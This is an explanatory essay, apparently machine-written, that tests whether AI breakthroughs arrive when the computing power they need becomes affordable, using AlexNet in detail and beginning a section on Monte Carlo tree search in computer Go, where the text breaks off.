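# Do breakthroughs in AI methods arrive when the computing power they need becomes available?

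## The claim and how it can be tested

Artificial intelligence has advanced partly by steady improvement and partly in jumps, when a method that few people used, or that had never worked well, suddenly beat the alternatives. One explanation of the jumps is that researchers already had the method, or most of it, and lacked only computers fast and cheap enough to run it. If that is right, breakthroughs follow the falling price of computation and could have been predicted from it. Rival explanations are that the field lacked data, money, attention or the idea itself.

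### Measuring compute and its price

Most of the methods in question are forms of machine learning. Researchers give a program examples instead of writing rules by hand, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers, called parameters, until the program handles the examples well. This takes a lot of arithmetic. *Compute* is the amount of calculation used to train, run or develop an AI system. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single calculation such as an addition or multiplication. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s).

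Researchers seldom publish the compute behind a result, so others have to estimate it. In 2018 OpenAI described two methods. The counting method multiplies the number of operations a network needs for each training example by the number of examples it processes. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the time they ran and a guess at the fraction of that speed they reached, usually a third. For AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that took five or six days to train on two graphics chips, the hardware method gives about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and the counting method 4.7 × 10¹⁷. The two rarely agree so closely, and OpenAI aimed only to be right within a factor of two or three. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses a shortcut for language models, estimating compute as roughly six times the number of parameters times the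 amount of training data. A model with a billion parameters trained on twenty billion words or word fragments therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

*Price-performance* is how much calculation a fixed sum of money buys. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) expresses it as calculations per second for each inflation-adjusted dollar spent on a GPU (graphics processing unit), a chip that does many simple calculations at once. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that the performance bought by the average dollar spent on AI chips has grown by an average of 49% a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. The growth was uneven, so a date estimated from the average rate can easily be off by a year. Performance per dollar grew 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to a new generation of chips.

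Better methods also stretch a budget. The usual measure of a method's worth is its *compute-equivalent gain*, a term from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They compare the compute C of a model that uses the method with the compute C′ that a model without it would need to perform equally well. The gain is C′/C. For example:

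- With the new method, 1 × 10²⁰ FLOP of training gives a score of 70%.
- Without it, the same score takes 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so the gain is 5.

*Effective compute* is physical training compute multiplied by this gain, so the first model in the example has an effective compute of 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Davidson and colleagues warn that a gain is specific to the test used to measure it. For example, teaching a model to use a calculator helps with sums but does little for translation. The gain can also depend on the size of the training run, which is why *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a function of compute.

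The computing power needed to reach a given level of performance changes over time. Ho and colleagues estimate that for language models it halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Epoch AI reviewed other estimates in its newsletter and found rates of improvement ranging from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. With this much uncertainty, even someone who could predict chip prices perfectly would be unsure when a given level of performance would become affordable.

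### Moravec, Sutton and Hooker

Hans Moravec (1998), a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made the boldest version of the claim in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* Moravec argued that AI improves as fast as researchers get faster machines, and estimated the computing speed needed to match the brain. The human retina carries out about a million edge and motion detections ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed some 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina, so matching it takes 100 million MIPS. Moravec expected home computers to reach that speed before 2030.

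The price part of this forecast has held up well. By Epoch AI's figures, a thousand dollars' worth of AI chip at the end of 2025 could perform roughly 9 × 10¹³ sixteen-bit operations a second at its peak, just short of Moravec's 10¹⁴ instructions. The comparison is rough, since an arithmetic operation is not the same as an instruction and a thousand dollars covers only a fraction of one of these chips. It also tests only the price of hardware, not whether advances in methods depended on it.

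Moravec's evidence was historical. Between 1960 and 1990 general computing power grew 100,000-fold, but the power available to AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS because budgets shrank as fast as prices fell. Researchers who had used machines costing a few million dollars in the 1960s were working on $10,000 workstations by the mid-1980s. After 1990 the power available to a program doubled yearly, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and software that read text and recognised speech began to work. Chess programmers had more power before 1990 because computer companies lent them their best machines for the publicity, and their programs kept improving throughout that period. This contrast is the best evidence in the essay because it compares fields with different amounts of compute in the same decades. But chess also had sponsors, public attention and an unambiguous score, which may have contributed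 to its progress.

In a later addition to its analysis, OpenAI estimated the compute used for well-known learning systems back to 1959. It found that this compute doubled about every two years until 2012, with little sign of the field's booms and busts. Both this finding and Moravec's freeze could be right, because Moravec tracked the speed of the machines that most AI researchers used, while OpenAI estimated the total calculation behind headline results. If so, the freeze describes the typical laboratory, and it is less clear that the laboratories behind the headline results were short of computing power.

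In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) called the hypothesis provocative and hopeful but complained that Moravec had not answered the objections to it. Hanson later said that if AI research were limited mostly by hardware, the best plan would be to skip most of the research, invest the money and spend it once the machines were good enough. Molloy (2000) quoted this in a mailing-list reply and disagreed, arguing that hardware was already ahead of software. That plan makes sense only if methods can be found quickly once the hardware exists, which is a much stronger assumption than that methods need the hardware.

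Richard Sutton (2019), a computer scientist known for work on learning by trial and reward, made a more cautious claim in *The Bitter Lesson*. Sutton wrote that researchers keep building human knowledge into their systems, which helps for a while and then stalls. The eventual breakthrough comes from general methods, above all search and learning, that can use however much computation is available. Sutton's examples are chess, the board game Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The claim is about which kind of method wins in the long run, and the essay gives no thresholds and hardly any dates. Sutton remarks that Go followed the pattern of chess twenty years later but does not explain the length of the delay. Sutton also does not treat computation as sufficient, since success came when it was plentiful "and a means was found to put it to good use". Large-scale computation won in all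 four fields, so the essay cannot show how often a general method gets the computation it needs and still fails.

Sara Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) focuses on the kind of hardware available rather than the amount. Hooker says an idea wins the "hardware lottery" when it succeeds because it suits the hardware and software of its day, whether or not it is better than its rivals. The main example is the neural network, a program built from layers of simple connected units. Training one consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers. The ordinary processors of the 1980s and 1990s were bad at this because data moved too slowly between processor and memory. GPUs, which were designed for graphics, happened to be good at it. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could pick out cats. A year later, other researchers solved the same task with two cores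 and four GPUs. That is a bigger change than any trend in the price of computation would predict for one year.

Hooker argues that software matters in the same way. Until the 1990s, AI researchers favoured LISP and Prolog, languages that suited logical rules but made neural networks cumbersome to write. Hooker appeals to the "Anna Karenina principle", which holds that an undertaking fails if any one of the many things it needs is missing. Breakthroughs therefore depend on several conditions happening to coincide, whereas for Moravec their timing depends only on the speed of affordable machines.

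### Four claims in one

The idea that breakthroughs arrive when enough compute becomes available combines four separate claims. The first, *necessity*, is that a method gives little or no benefit below some level of compute, called the *enabling threshold*. The second, *timing*, is that success comes soon after compute passes the threshold. The third, *sufficiency*, is that passing the threshold is enough for success. The fourth, *predictability*, is that somebody could have known the threshold beforehand.

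Some of these can hold when others fail, as an invented case shows. Suppose a method needs 10¹⁸ FLOP, and a university group can first afford that much in 2005. The group tries the method that year and fails because the only suitable set of labelled examples is too small. A larger set appears in 2012, and the method works. Necessity holds, since no smaller run would have succeeded even with the better data. Sufficiency fails, because the group had enough compute in 2005 and the method still didn't work. Timing fails because the breakthrough came seven years after the compute became affordable. Predictability also fails if nobody knew the figure of 10¹⁸ before the successful run.

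Moravec comes close to asserting all four for AI as a whole, though he bases the threshold on the size of the brain rather than the needs of any particular method. Sutton and Hooker both think some methods need a great deal of computation, but deny that having it is enough. People who cite the three together to support forecasting from hardware trends are applying Moravec's confidence about dates to the better-supported claim that computation is necessary.

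Each part of the claim can be tested separately. Necessity is false for a method that would have worked on machines from ten years earlier. A long delay after the compute became affordable counts against timing, and a failed attempt that had enough compute counts against sufficiency. Showing that a breakthrough was predictable requires a forecast, or at least a calculation that somebody could have made from evidence available at the time.

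### What "available" means

The date when the compute for a method became available depends on what counts as available. It could be when a national laboratory or large company first had enough compute to run the method, when an ordinary research group could afford to run it, or when that group could afford to run it repeatedly, changing one thing at a time until it worked.

By Moravec's estimates, the computing power to match a brain would exist some fifteen years or more before it was cheap. The largest supercomputers of 1998 cost tens of millions of dollars and could do a few million MIPS. Moravec thought their successors a decade later would be more than powerful enough to match a brain, but that nobody would use them for that because physicists and engineers had better uses for them. AI would have to wait until the 2020s, when the same power would cost about $1,000. A breakthrough in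 2024 would therefore be prompt if measured from when the computing power became cheap, but very late if measured from when it first existed.

If price-performance doubles every *T* years and the budget stays fixed, a group that can only just afford one training run must wait *T* × log₂ *n* years to afford *n* runs. At Epoch AI's doubling time of 1.7 years, the wait for a hundred runs is about eleven years. This matters because new methods rarely work at the first attempt. The computing used to find and test a method, its *experiment compute*, can be many times what the final training run uses.

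Budgets also change. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable AI models has grown 4.1-fold a year, far faster than chips have become cheaper. OpenAI attributed the growth after 2012 mainly to researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. That willingness depends on whether people believe in the method. A team may reach the compute a method needs because chips got cheaper, or because an earlier result persuaded somebody to spend ten times as much. In the second case, money and attention are arguably the cause of the breakthrough. Research also influences which hardware gets built. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that researchers write algorithms for machines that are not yet widely available, partly because this creates a market for those machines. The availability of compute therefore depends partly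 on AI research itself.

### Questions for each case

Five questions put the claim to a particular breakthrough:

1. When did somebody first publish the method?
2. When did its compute become affordable, and to whom?
3. When did it succeed?
4. Did the same method fail earlier with less compute?
5. What else arrived at the same time?

The *lag* is the number of years between when the compute a method needs becomes affordable and when the method succeeds. If an old method succeeds soon after its compute becomes affordable, compute was probably the constraint. If the compute was affordable for years before anybody proposed the method, the constraint was probably the idea. If an old method keeps failing, or everyone ignores it, long after its compute becomes affordable, it was missing something else, such as data, software or interest. When a new idea arrives at the same time as the compute it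 needs, we can't tell from the dates which one was the constraint.

The variational auto-encoder, a neural network that learns to generate examples resembling its training data, is a clear case of a breakthrough delayed by a missing idea rather than a lack of computing power. It was introduced in December 2013, and OpenAI estimated that training it took less than 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, about a thousandth of what AlexNet took. One of the two graphics chips used to train AlexNet could do that in about 15 minutes, or a hundred trial runs in little more than a day. Researchers could have afforded this much computing well before 2013.

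Evidence in favour of compute needs more care, because the choice of threshold can make the lag between the compute becoming available and the breakthrough look short. If the threshold is the amount of compute the winning system used, the lag will be near zero in almost every case, even when a tenth of that amount would have been enough, because ambitious teams tend to train on as much compute as they can get. Earlier failures, or later attempts to get the same result with less compute, give a threshold that does not depend on how much the winning team had.

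A short lag may also be consistent with more than one limiting input. In Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms* (2016), Alexander Wissner-Gross applied much the same test to data. He looked at six well-known advances between 1994 and 2015, which came on average about eighteen years after the key algorithm was published and less than three years after the key dataset was released. He inferred that datasets may have been the limiting factor. But the calculation leaves out hardware, and one of the six cases is Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Wissner-Gross credits a collection of 700,000 grandmaster games, then six years old. Sutton credits massive search, and Moravec points to 256 special-purpose chips that together examined 200 million positions a second. All of these inputs were recent in 1997, so the dates are consistent with each explanation.

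An experiment that changes one input and holds the rest fixed would settle such a dispute. Hooker concedes that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware, but people have occasionally tested this. Ho and colleagues describe a test on SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to make a logical formula true. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider ran solvers from 2019 on computers from 1999, and solvers from the early 2000s on hardware from 2019. The two pairings solved similar numbers of problems, so two decades of better methods helped about as much as two decades of better machines. The equivalent test for a breakthrough in AI is to run the old method with the new amount of computing power, or the new method with the old amount, and see how much of the improvement remains.

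## Deep convolutional networks and the 2012 ImageNet result

AlexNet is a good first case because most of its parts were old. Convolutional networks date from the 1980s, but they became the best way to recognise objects in photographs only in 2012, when three researchers at the University of Toronto trained a large one on graphics cards. The researchers also recorded their hardware, training time and the effect of each new technique, so readers can check how much of the success came from computing power.

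### How a convolutional network works

A digital photograph is a grid of numbers that give the colour of each point. In a plain neural network, every unit in the first layer connects to every number in the grid, and each connection has its own weight, an adjustable parameter. Each unit multiplies its inputs by their weights, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function.

A convolutional network needs far fewer weights than a fully connected one because each unit connects only to a small patch of the image, and units at different positions share the same weights. In effect, the network slides a small grid of weights, called a *kernel*, across the image and records how strongly each patch matches it. One kernel might respond to vertical edges and another to patches of green. Later layers apply kernels to the output of earlier ones, so they respond to combinations of features.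 Pooling layers in between keep only the strongest response in each small block, so a feature's exact position matters less. At the end, fully connected layers turn the features into a score for each category.

AlexNet's first layer shows how much sharing weights reduces their number. The layer has 290,400 units and the image supplies 150,528 numbers, so connecting every unit to every number would take about 44 billion weights. Instead, the layer has 96 kernels, each covering 11 × 11 points in three colours, for a total of about 35,000 weights. But applying each kernel at 3,025 positions takes about 105 million multiplications per image. Sharing weights makes a network much easier to train, but the network still needs a lot of computation.

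Training needs labelled images. The network scores an image, and the program measures the error E between the scores and the correct label. *Backpropagation* then works backwards through the layers to find how much E would change if each weight changed slightly. The program moves every weight w a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

w ← w − η × ∂E/∂w

Here η is the size of the step. The program repeats this for every image, usually in small batches, and goes through the whole collection many times.

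Kunihiko Fukushima published the layered design of convolutional networks in 1980 as the neocognitron, but he did not train it by backpropagation. The mathematics of backpropagation goes back to the 1970s, and several groups showed in the mid-1980s that it could train networks with more than one layer. In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues used it to train a convolutional network to read handwritten digits from postal codes. The network had 9,760 parameters and learned from 7,291 images of 16 × 16 pixels. After three days of training on a workstation, it misread 5% of the test digits.

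The method worked in 1989 on a small problem, recognising digits. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* reports that LeCun's technology at one point read more than a tenth of all cheques deposited in the United States, but that attempts to use neural networks on larger and more complex images went badly. The question is why it took 23 years to get from digits to photographs.

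### The 2012 contest

ImageNet is a collection of more than 15 million labelled photographs in about 22,000 categories. Its annual contest used a subset of 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. The usual score was the top-5 error, the share of test images whose correct label was not among a program's five best guesses.

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012) described a network with five convolutional layers, three fully connected layers and 60 million parameters. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained it for 90 passes through the images on two GTX 580 cards, which were made for computer games and cost about $500 each at launch. Their entry in the 2012 ImageNet competition had a top-5 error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up, which combined several classifiers trained on hand-designed image features.

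Krizhevsky and colleagues reached the 15.3% error by averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on the full ImageNet collection. A single network trained for six days had an error of 18.2%, and averaging five similar ones gave 16.4%. The usual estimate of AlexNet's compute, about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, covers one network, so the winning entry took at least five times as much. One network would still have won by eight percentage points.

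AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* estimates that AlexNet's improvement in 2012 was equal to three to six years of progress at the previous rate, depending on whether the error itself, its logarithm or its reciprocal is extrapolated. The ImageNet contest had run only twice before, so the previous rate is little more than a guess. In a review of AI benchmarks, Constantin also found a clear break in image recognition in 2012, but could not tell whether it exceeded what the extra processing power alone would have produced.

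### Graphics cards before AlexNet

By 2012, researchers had been running neural networks on graphics cards for eight years. Oh and Jung (2004), in *GPU implementation of neural networks*, made a text-detection program 20 times faster by doing its matrix multiplications on an ATI Radeon 9700 Pro. Steinkraus, Buck and Simard (2006), in *Using GPUs for machine learning algorithms*, got only a little over a threefold speed-up for a two-layer network, both in training and in use.

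Chellapilla, Puri and Simard (2006), in *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing*, ran a convolutional network on a graphics card 3.1 to 4.1 times faster than the original CPU program. They also sped up the CPU program by 2.4 to 3.0 times by turning each convolution into one large matrix multiplication. The graphics card was therefore only about 1.3 to 1.4 times faster than well-written CPU code, so this result gave researchers little reason to switch.

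By 2009, graphics cards had become much faster, and their manufacturer NVIDIA had released CUDA, a general programming language for them, in 2007. Until then, programmers had to express every calculation as a series of drawing operations. Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, used a GTX 280 to train deep belief networks, which learn the structure of unlabelled data one layer at a time. Their program ran up to 70 times faster than on a dual-core processor. Training a network with 100 million parameters took about a day instead of several weeks. Comparable published networks had between 1.6 and 3.8 million parameters, and AlexNet, three years later, had 60 million. Scherer and Behnke (2009), in *Accelerating Large-scale Convolutional Neural Networks with Parallel Graphics Multiprocessors*, sped up convolutional networks about a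 hundredfold and wrote that this made it possible to apply them to high-resolution photographs.

In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) returned to a plain network without convolutions and trained a large one on a single GTX 280 graphics card. It misread 0.35% of the digits in MNIST, a standard test set, compared with 0.39% for the best previously published result. Training took 114.5 hours. The card was about 40 times faster than an ordinary processor, so training would have taken roughly six months without it. Cireşan and colleagues concluded that progress in hardware may matter more than progress in algorithms. Their result is close to a clean test of the compute explanation, because the training algorithm was decades old and the labelled digits had been available since 1998. However, the network also needed a stream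 of artificially distorted digits, a technique that other researchers had introduced by 2003.

Cireşan, Meier and colleagues came closer to AlexNet in *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (2011). They trained deep convolutional networks on GTX 480 and 580 graphics cards, 10 to 60 times faster than on a processor. The networks set records on three small benchmarks, but only narrowly on the hardest, CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs in ten categories. The error there was 19.51%, against 20.40% for the previous best. Later that year a group of such networks won a contest to recognise traffic signs and made fewer mistakes than people, whose error rate was 1.19%. In his survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), Jürgen Schmidhuber, who worked on these systems, called the result the first superhuman visual pattern recognition in a controlled competition.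 But he also wrote that such networks were not a breakthrough in the scientific sense, because their components already existed.

### When AlexNet's training became affordable

OpenAI's count for AlexNet starts from 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps for each image. Each step is two operations, and a training step takes about three times as much work as simply classifying the image. With 1.2 million images and 90 passes, the total is

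0.75 × 10⁹ × 2 × 3 × 1.2 × 10⁶ × 90 ≈ 4.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP,

or 4.7 × 10¹⁷ with less rounding.

An ordinary laboratory could probably have paid for one AlexNet training run in 2009, give or take a year. Cireşan and colleagues found that their program ran two to three times faster on a GTX 480 than on a GTX 285, which is from the same generation as the GTX 280 that Raina and colleagues used. Two of the older cards would therefore have needed about two to three weeks to train AlexNet instead of five or six days. Memory was a bigger problem. AlexNet was too large for one card with 3 GB, and the GTX 280 had 1 GB, although Raina and colleagues mention that cards with up to 4 GB were on sale.

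A smaller network would still have won by a wide margin. When Krizhevsky and colleagues halved the kernels in most convolutional layers and trained on a single GPU, the top-5 error rose by only 1.2 points. There is no sign of a sharp threshold near 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The amount of computing used reflects what two GPUs could do in a week and how long the researchers were willing to wait. They described that waiting time as one of the two main limits on the network's size.

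A supercomputer could have trained AlexNet in 1998, fourteen years before anybody did. The largest machines that year did a few million MIPS by Moravec's figures. If one instruction counts as one operation and a program kept such a machine busy a sixth of the time, the training would have taken about eleven days.

Neither date takes experiments into account. AlexNet's units used the function max(0, x), which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. Earlier networks, including those of Cireşan and colleagues, mostly used tanh, a smooth curve that flattens out for large inputs and so slows learning. In a test on CIFAR-10, a small network with these *rectified linear units* reached a given training error six times faster than one with tanh. If the same factor held for AlexNet, each run with tanh would have taken about a month. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that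 they could not have experimented with such large networks using the older function. Cireşan and colleagues put the growth of computing power per euro at 100- to 1,000-fold a decade. At that rate, better hardware would take between two and a half and four years to match the sixfold gain from changing one line of the program.

### Was it the data?

The main rival explanation to computing power is the ImageNet dataset. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image classification*, the database came out in 2009 and the contest began in 2010. Most earlier sets of labelled images held tens of thousands of pictures. ImageNet's makers took pictures from the web and paid people to label them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, so the dataset did not follow from cheaper chips.

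When a magazine reprinted *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* in 2017, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton added an explanation of the delay. They wrote in the prologue that deep networks had needed "far more labeled data and hugely more computation". In the epilogue, they gave most weight to the data, calling ImageNet the "essential missing ingredient".

Wissner-Gross's comparison in Edge points the same way. These are the six cases behind its averages of about eighteen years for algorithms and less than three for datasets:

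| Breakthrough | Age of the algorithm (years) | Age of the dataset (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | 10 | 3 |
| Deep Blue at chess, 1997 | 14 | 6 |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | 17 | 0 |
| IBM's Watson on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | 20 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet on ImageNet, 2014 | 25 | 4 |
| DeepMind's Atari player, 2015 | 23 | 2 |

Wissner-Gross chose the "most publicized" advances of the period, so the list contains only successes and doesn't show how many large datasets led to nothing. Its vision entry is GoogLeNet, although AlexNet had achieved the jump in accuracy two years earlier with the same data.

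A more serious problem is that the two columns use different rules. Each dataset is dated by the version the winner used, but most of the algorithms are dated by an early ancestor, since five of the six systems used only "a variant" of the published method. Watson's documents, for example, came largely from Wikipedia and are dated by their last update, a year before the win. Dating those five algorithms by the version that won would make them look new too. By the same rule, AlexNet's data was two years old in 2012 and its graphics cards were about the same age, so the averages can't separate the effect of data from that of hardware.

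The experiments of Cireşan and colleagues on CIFAR-10 are better evidence, because they changed one thing at a time. Starting from a network with 100 maps in each layer, they shifted the training images slightly at random to make the data more varied. The error fell from 28.9% to 20.3%, and each pass through the data took about a fifth longer. They then widened the network to 400 maps, which made each pass take eight times as long as with 100 but lowered the error only to 19.5%. Widening beyond 300 maps helped little. With 50,000 labelled images, more computing power could do little more to reduce the error.

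Krizhevsky and colleagues reported that AlexNet *overfitted* substantially even with 1.2 million training images, meaning that it learned those examples too closely and did worse on new ones. To reduce this, they trained it on random crops and mirror images of the photographs and used *dropout*, which switches off a random half of the units in some layers at each training step so that no unit can rely on particular others. Dropout was new in 2012 and roughly doubled the number of training steps needed. Hinton's group had tested it on the same kind of hardware, judging by OpenAI's estimate for the dropout paper, which assumes one GTX 580 running for four days.

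Enough labelled images existed in 2009, the year in which an ordinary laboratory could first have paid for the training run. Krizhevsky and colleagues also tested their design on the autumn 2009 version of ImageNet, which had 8.9 million images in about 10,000 categories, and cut the best published top-5 error from 60.9% to 40.9%. Something other than data and computing power must therefore explain the three-year delay until 2012. Rectified units, which Nair and Hinton brought into use in 2010, and dropout explain some of it.

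Part of the delay came from researchers' doubts about neural networks. According to the 2017 prologue, a leading vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and colleagues on the grounds that it used neural networks and so offered no insight into how to design a vision system. Many researchers had also concluded that deep networks were too hard to train from random starting weights. This may be why Raina and colleagues were training on unlabelled data, even though they had fast graphics cards and a network larger than AlexNet. After the contest, vision researchers switched to deep networks within a year or two, which would have been impossible if most groups had still been waiting for affordable hardware.

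### Changing one input at a time

In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt LeCun's 1989 digit reader and tried to improve it with what the field had learned since. The original images were lost, so Karpathy took the same number of digits from MNIST and shrank them to the same size. Training had taken three days in 1989 and now took about 90 seconds on a laptop. The rebuilt network misread 4.1% of the test digits, close to the original 5%.

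Karpathy then kept the network's size and the training images fixed and added modern methods one at a time. A newer measure of error helped the network fit its training data but left the test error at 4.4%. A newer way of choosing step sizes cut the test error to 3.6%, and shifting the images by a pixel or so cut it to 2.2%. Adding dropout and rectified units brought it to 1.6%. Altogether, the number of mistakes fell from 82 to 32 out of 2,007 test images.

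These gains required more computation. The final version needed 80 passes through the data instead of 23, so training it in 1989 would have taken about twelve days instead of three, which was still practical. Dropout and random shifts would have worked on the hardware of 1989, but researchers did without them because nobody had thought of them or shown that they mattered. Rectified units made no substantial difference by themselves in such a small network, although they were vital to AlexNet. Researchers limited to small networks would have had trouble discovering ideas that, unlike dropout and random shifts, help only in large ones.

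Karpathy also tried training on about seven times as many digits. The error fell from 4.1% to 2.7% without modern methods, and to 1.25% with them. But the test of data alone used 100 passes through 50,000 images, 30 times as much training as the original run, and would have taken about three months on the 1989 workstation. A bigger dataset could have helped LeCun's group only if the group also had much more computer time, so it is hard to treat data and compute as separate explanations. Karpathy judged that after these improvements, further progress would have needed a larger network and therefore a bigger computer.

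The opposite experiment holds performance fixed and measures how little compute newer methods need. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) trained later networks and measured the compute each needed to match the 79.1% top-5 accuracy of their version of AlexNet. By 2019 the most efficient network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved every 16 months. Moore's law would have made hardware 11 times more efficient over the same seven years.

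GoogLeNet, from 2014, cut the computation needed to match AlexNet's accuracy by a factor of 4.3. It did more arithmetic on each image than AlexNet but needed 11 times fewer passes through the training data. EfficientNet, the 2019 record-holder, needed 22 times fewer passes than AlexNet and half the arithmetic per pass. Hernandez and Brown credit several changes, including fewer connections, residual connections (shortcuts that let signals skip layers) and automated searches for good designs.

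The figure of 44 depends on some arbitrary choices. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if training had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. Reducing the later networks' step size more smoothly often changed their measured efficiency by a factor of two to four. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* later used about a hundred vision models and found faster improvement, equivalent to doubling compute every nine months.

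On any of these figures, the compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy depends heavily on which methods researchers know. With 2019 methods it takes about 10¹⁶ FLOP, roughly what the 2010 digit network used on its single card (counting six operations for each update of a weight). Those methods might even have matched AlexNet on 2002 hardware. If computing power per euro was 100 to 1,000 times lower in 2002 than in 2012, the same money would have bought hardware that took between a year and a half and fifteen years to train AlexNet. A method 44 times more efficient would have cut this to between two weeks and four months. Nobody had such a method in 2002, and it is doubtful that anybody could have found one without years of experiments on faster machines.

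### AlexNet and the five questions

The growth in computing power since 1989 was clearly necessary for the 2012 result. By OpenAI's counting method, LeCun's 1989 network took about 6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP to train, and AlexNet took seven million times more. LeCun's workstation would have needed some 60,000 years to train AlexNet. Even with the 44-fold saving, it would have needed about 1,400 years. It is harder to show that the growth just before 2012 was necessary. Earlier attempts on large images failed with less compute, but they also had less data. Nobody seems to have published the decisive comparison, which would train a network of AlexNet's type on ImageNet with only the computing power available in 2002 or 2005.

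The 2012 result came about three years after a laboratory could first afford a training run, which fits the computing explanation fairly well. The lag is shorter if the laboratory had to afford dozens of runs, and fourteen years if measured from the supercomputers of 1998. The three-year figure is the most relevant because the people who believed in neural networks were in ordinary university groups. But the ImageNet dataset also came out three years before the result, so the dates support computing power and data equally as explanations.

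Compute was not sufficient for a breakthrough. Google's cat-detecting network, described in *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (Ranzato, Monga and colleagues, 2012), used far more of it than AlexNet did in the same year. Google trained the network, which had a billion connections, on 10 million unlabelled images, using 16,000 processor cores for three days. If each core could do ten billion operations a second and ran at 17% of its peak, as OpenAI assumes for ordinary processors, the training took about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, some fifteen times as much as AlexNet's. Vision researchers nevertheless adopted AlexNet's method, which used labelled images and two gaming graphics cards.

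Computing trends would not have given a forecaster in 1989 a precise date for the breakthrough. Even if the forecaster had known that photographs would take seven million times more compute than digits, the predicted date would have been 2012 if computing power per euro grew 1,000-fold a decade, or 2023 if it grew 100-fold. Both rates lie within the range that Cireşan and colleagues gave with hindsight, and nobody knew the factor of seven million until the network had been built.

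By the end of 2011 the evidence was much better. Large networks running on graphics cards had set records on digits and small photographs and had beaten people at recognising traffic signs, and ImageNet, a far bigger labelled collection, was available to anyone. It would have been reasonable to forecast that such networks would soon win on ImageNet, though without a precise date. Krizhevsky and colleagues then forecast that their own results could improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets". By 2015 the error had fallen by a further factor of three, but they credited deeper networks and many technical advances as well as better hardware.

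## Monte Carlo tree search and the 2006 jump in computer Go

The data and computing power behind AlexNet became available at about the same time, so the dates don't show which of them determined its timing. Computer Go is a clearer case. In 2006 a new search method, Monte Carlo tree search, took programs past their older rivals on small boards. It needed only the rules of the game, with no training examples, so a shortage of data can't explain why it arrived when it did.

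In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, capture stones they completely surround, and try to control more territory. The full board has 19 × 19 intersections, but beginners and programmers often use a 9 × 9 board. Amateur ranks rise from 30 kyu to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan to 7 dan. Each step is worth about one handicap stone, an extra stone the weaker player places before the game starts. Professionals have a separate dan scale.

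### Why chess-style search failed

A chess program lists its possible moves, the replies to them, the replies to those, and so on to some depth. It scores the final positions with an evaluation function, which adds up values for the pieces and their locations. Then it works backwards, assuming each side chooses its best move. This method is called minimax search. A shortcut called alpha-beta pruning skips branches that cannot affect the result.

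Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014), in *Go-bot, Go*, put the number of legal moves per turn at about 40 in chess and more than 250 in Go. Looking four moves ahead without pruning therefore means examining about 2.6 million sequences in chess and 3.9 billion in Go. But the number of moves was not the only obstacle. Coulom pointed out in *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2006) that Go on a 9 × 9 board has fewer positions than chess and about as many moves per turn, yet chess methods still could not beat experienced players at it.

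The bigger problem was the evaluation function. The value of a Go stone depends on whether its group will survive, which may become clear only 50 or 100 moves later. Programmers tried to compensate by entering thousands of patterns by hand. Gelly and Silver (2011), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search and Rapid Action Value Estimation in Computer Go*, judged that after thirty years of such work, programs evaluated positions no better than a weak amateur.

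### How Monte Carlo tree search works

Monte Carlo evaluation replaces the evaluation function with statistics. The program plays random legal moves for both sides until the game ends, when the result is easy to count. It repeats this thousands of times and takes the share of wins as the value of the position. Monte Carlo tree search also uses the results so far to decide which moves to simulate next. Each simulation has four steps:

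1. **Selection.** Starting from the current position, the program follows the most promising moves through the tree of positions it has stored.
2. **Expansion.** When it reaches a position outside the tree, it adds that position.
3. **Simulation.** It plays random moves from there to the end of the game.
4. **Backup.** It adds the result to the win and visit counts of every stored position it passed through.

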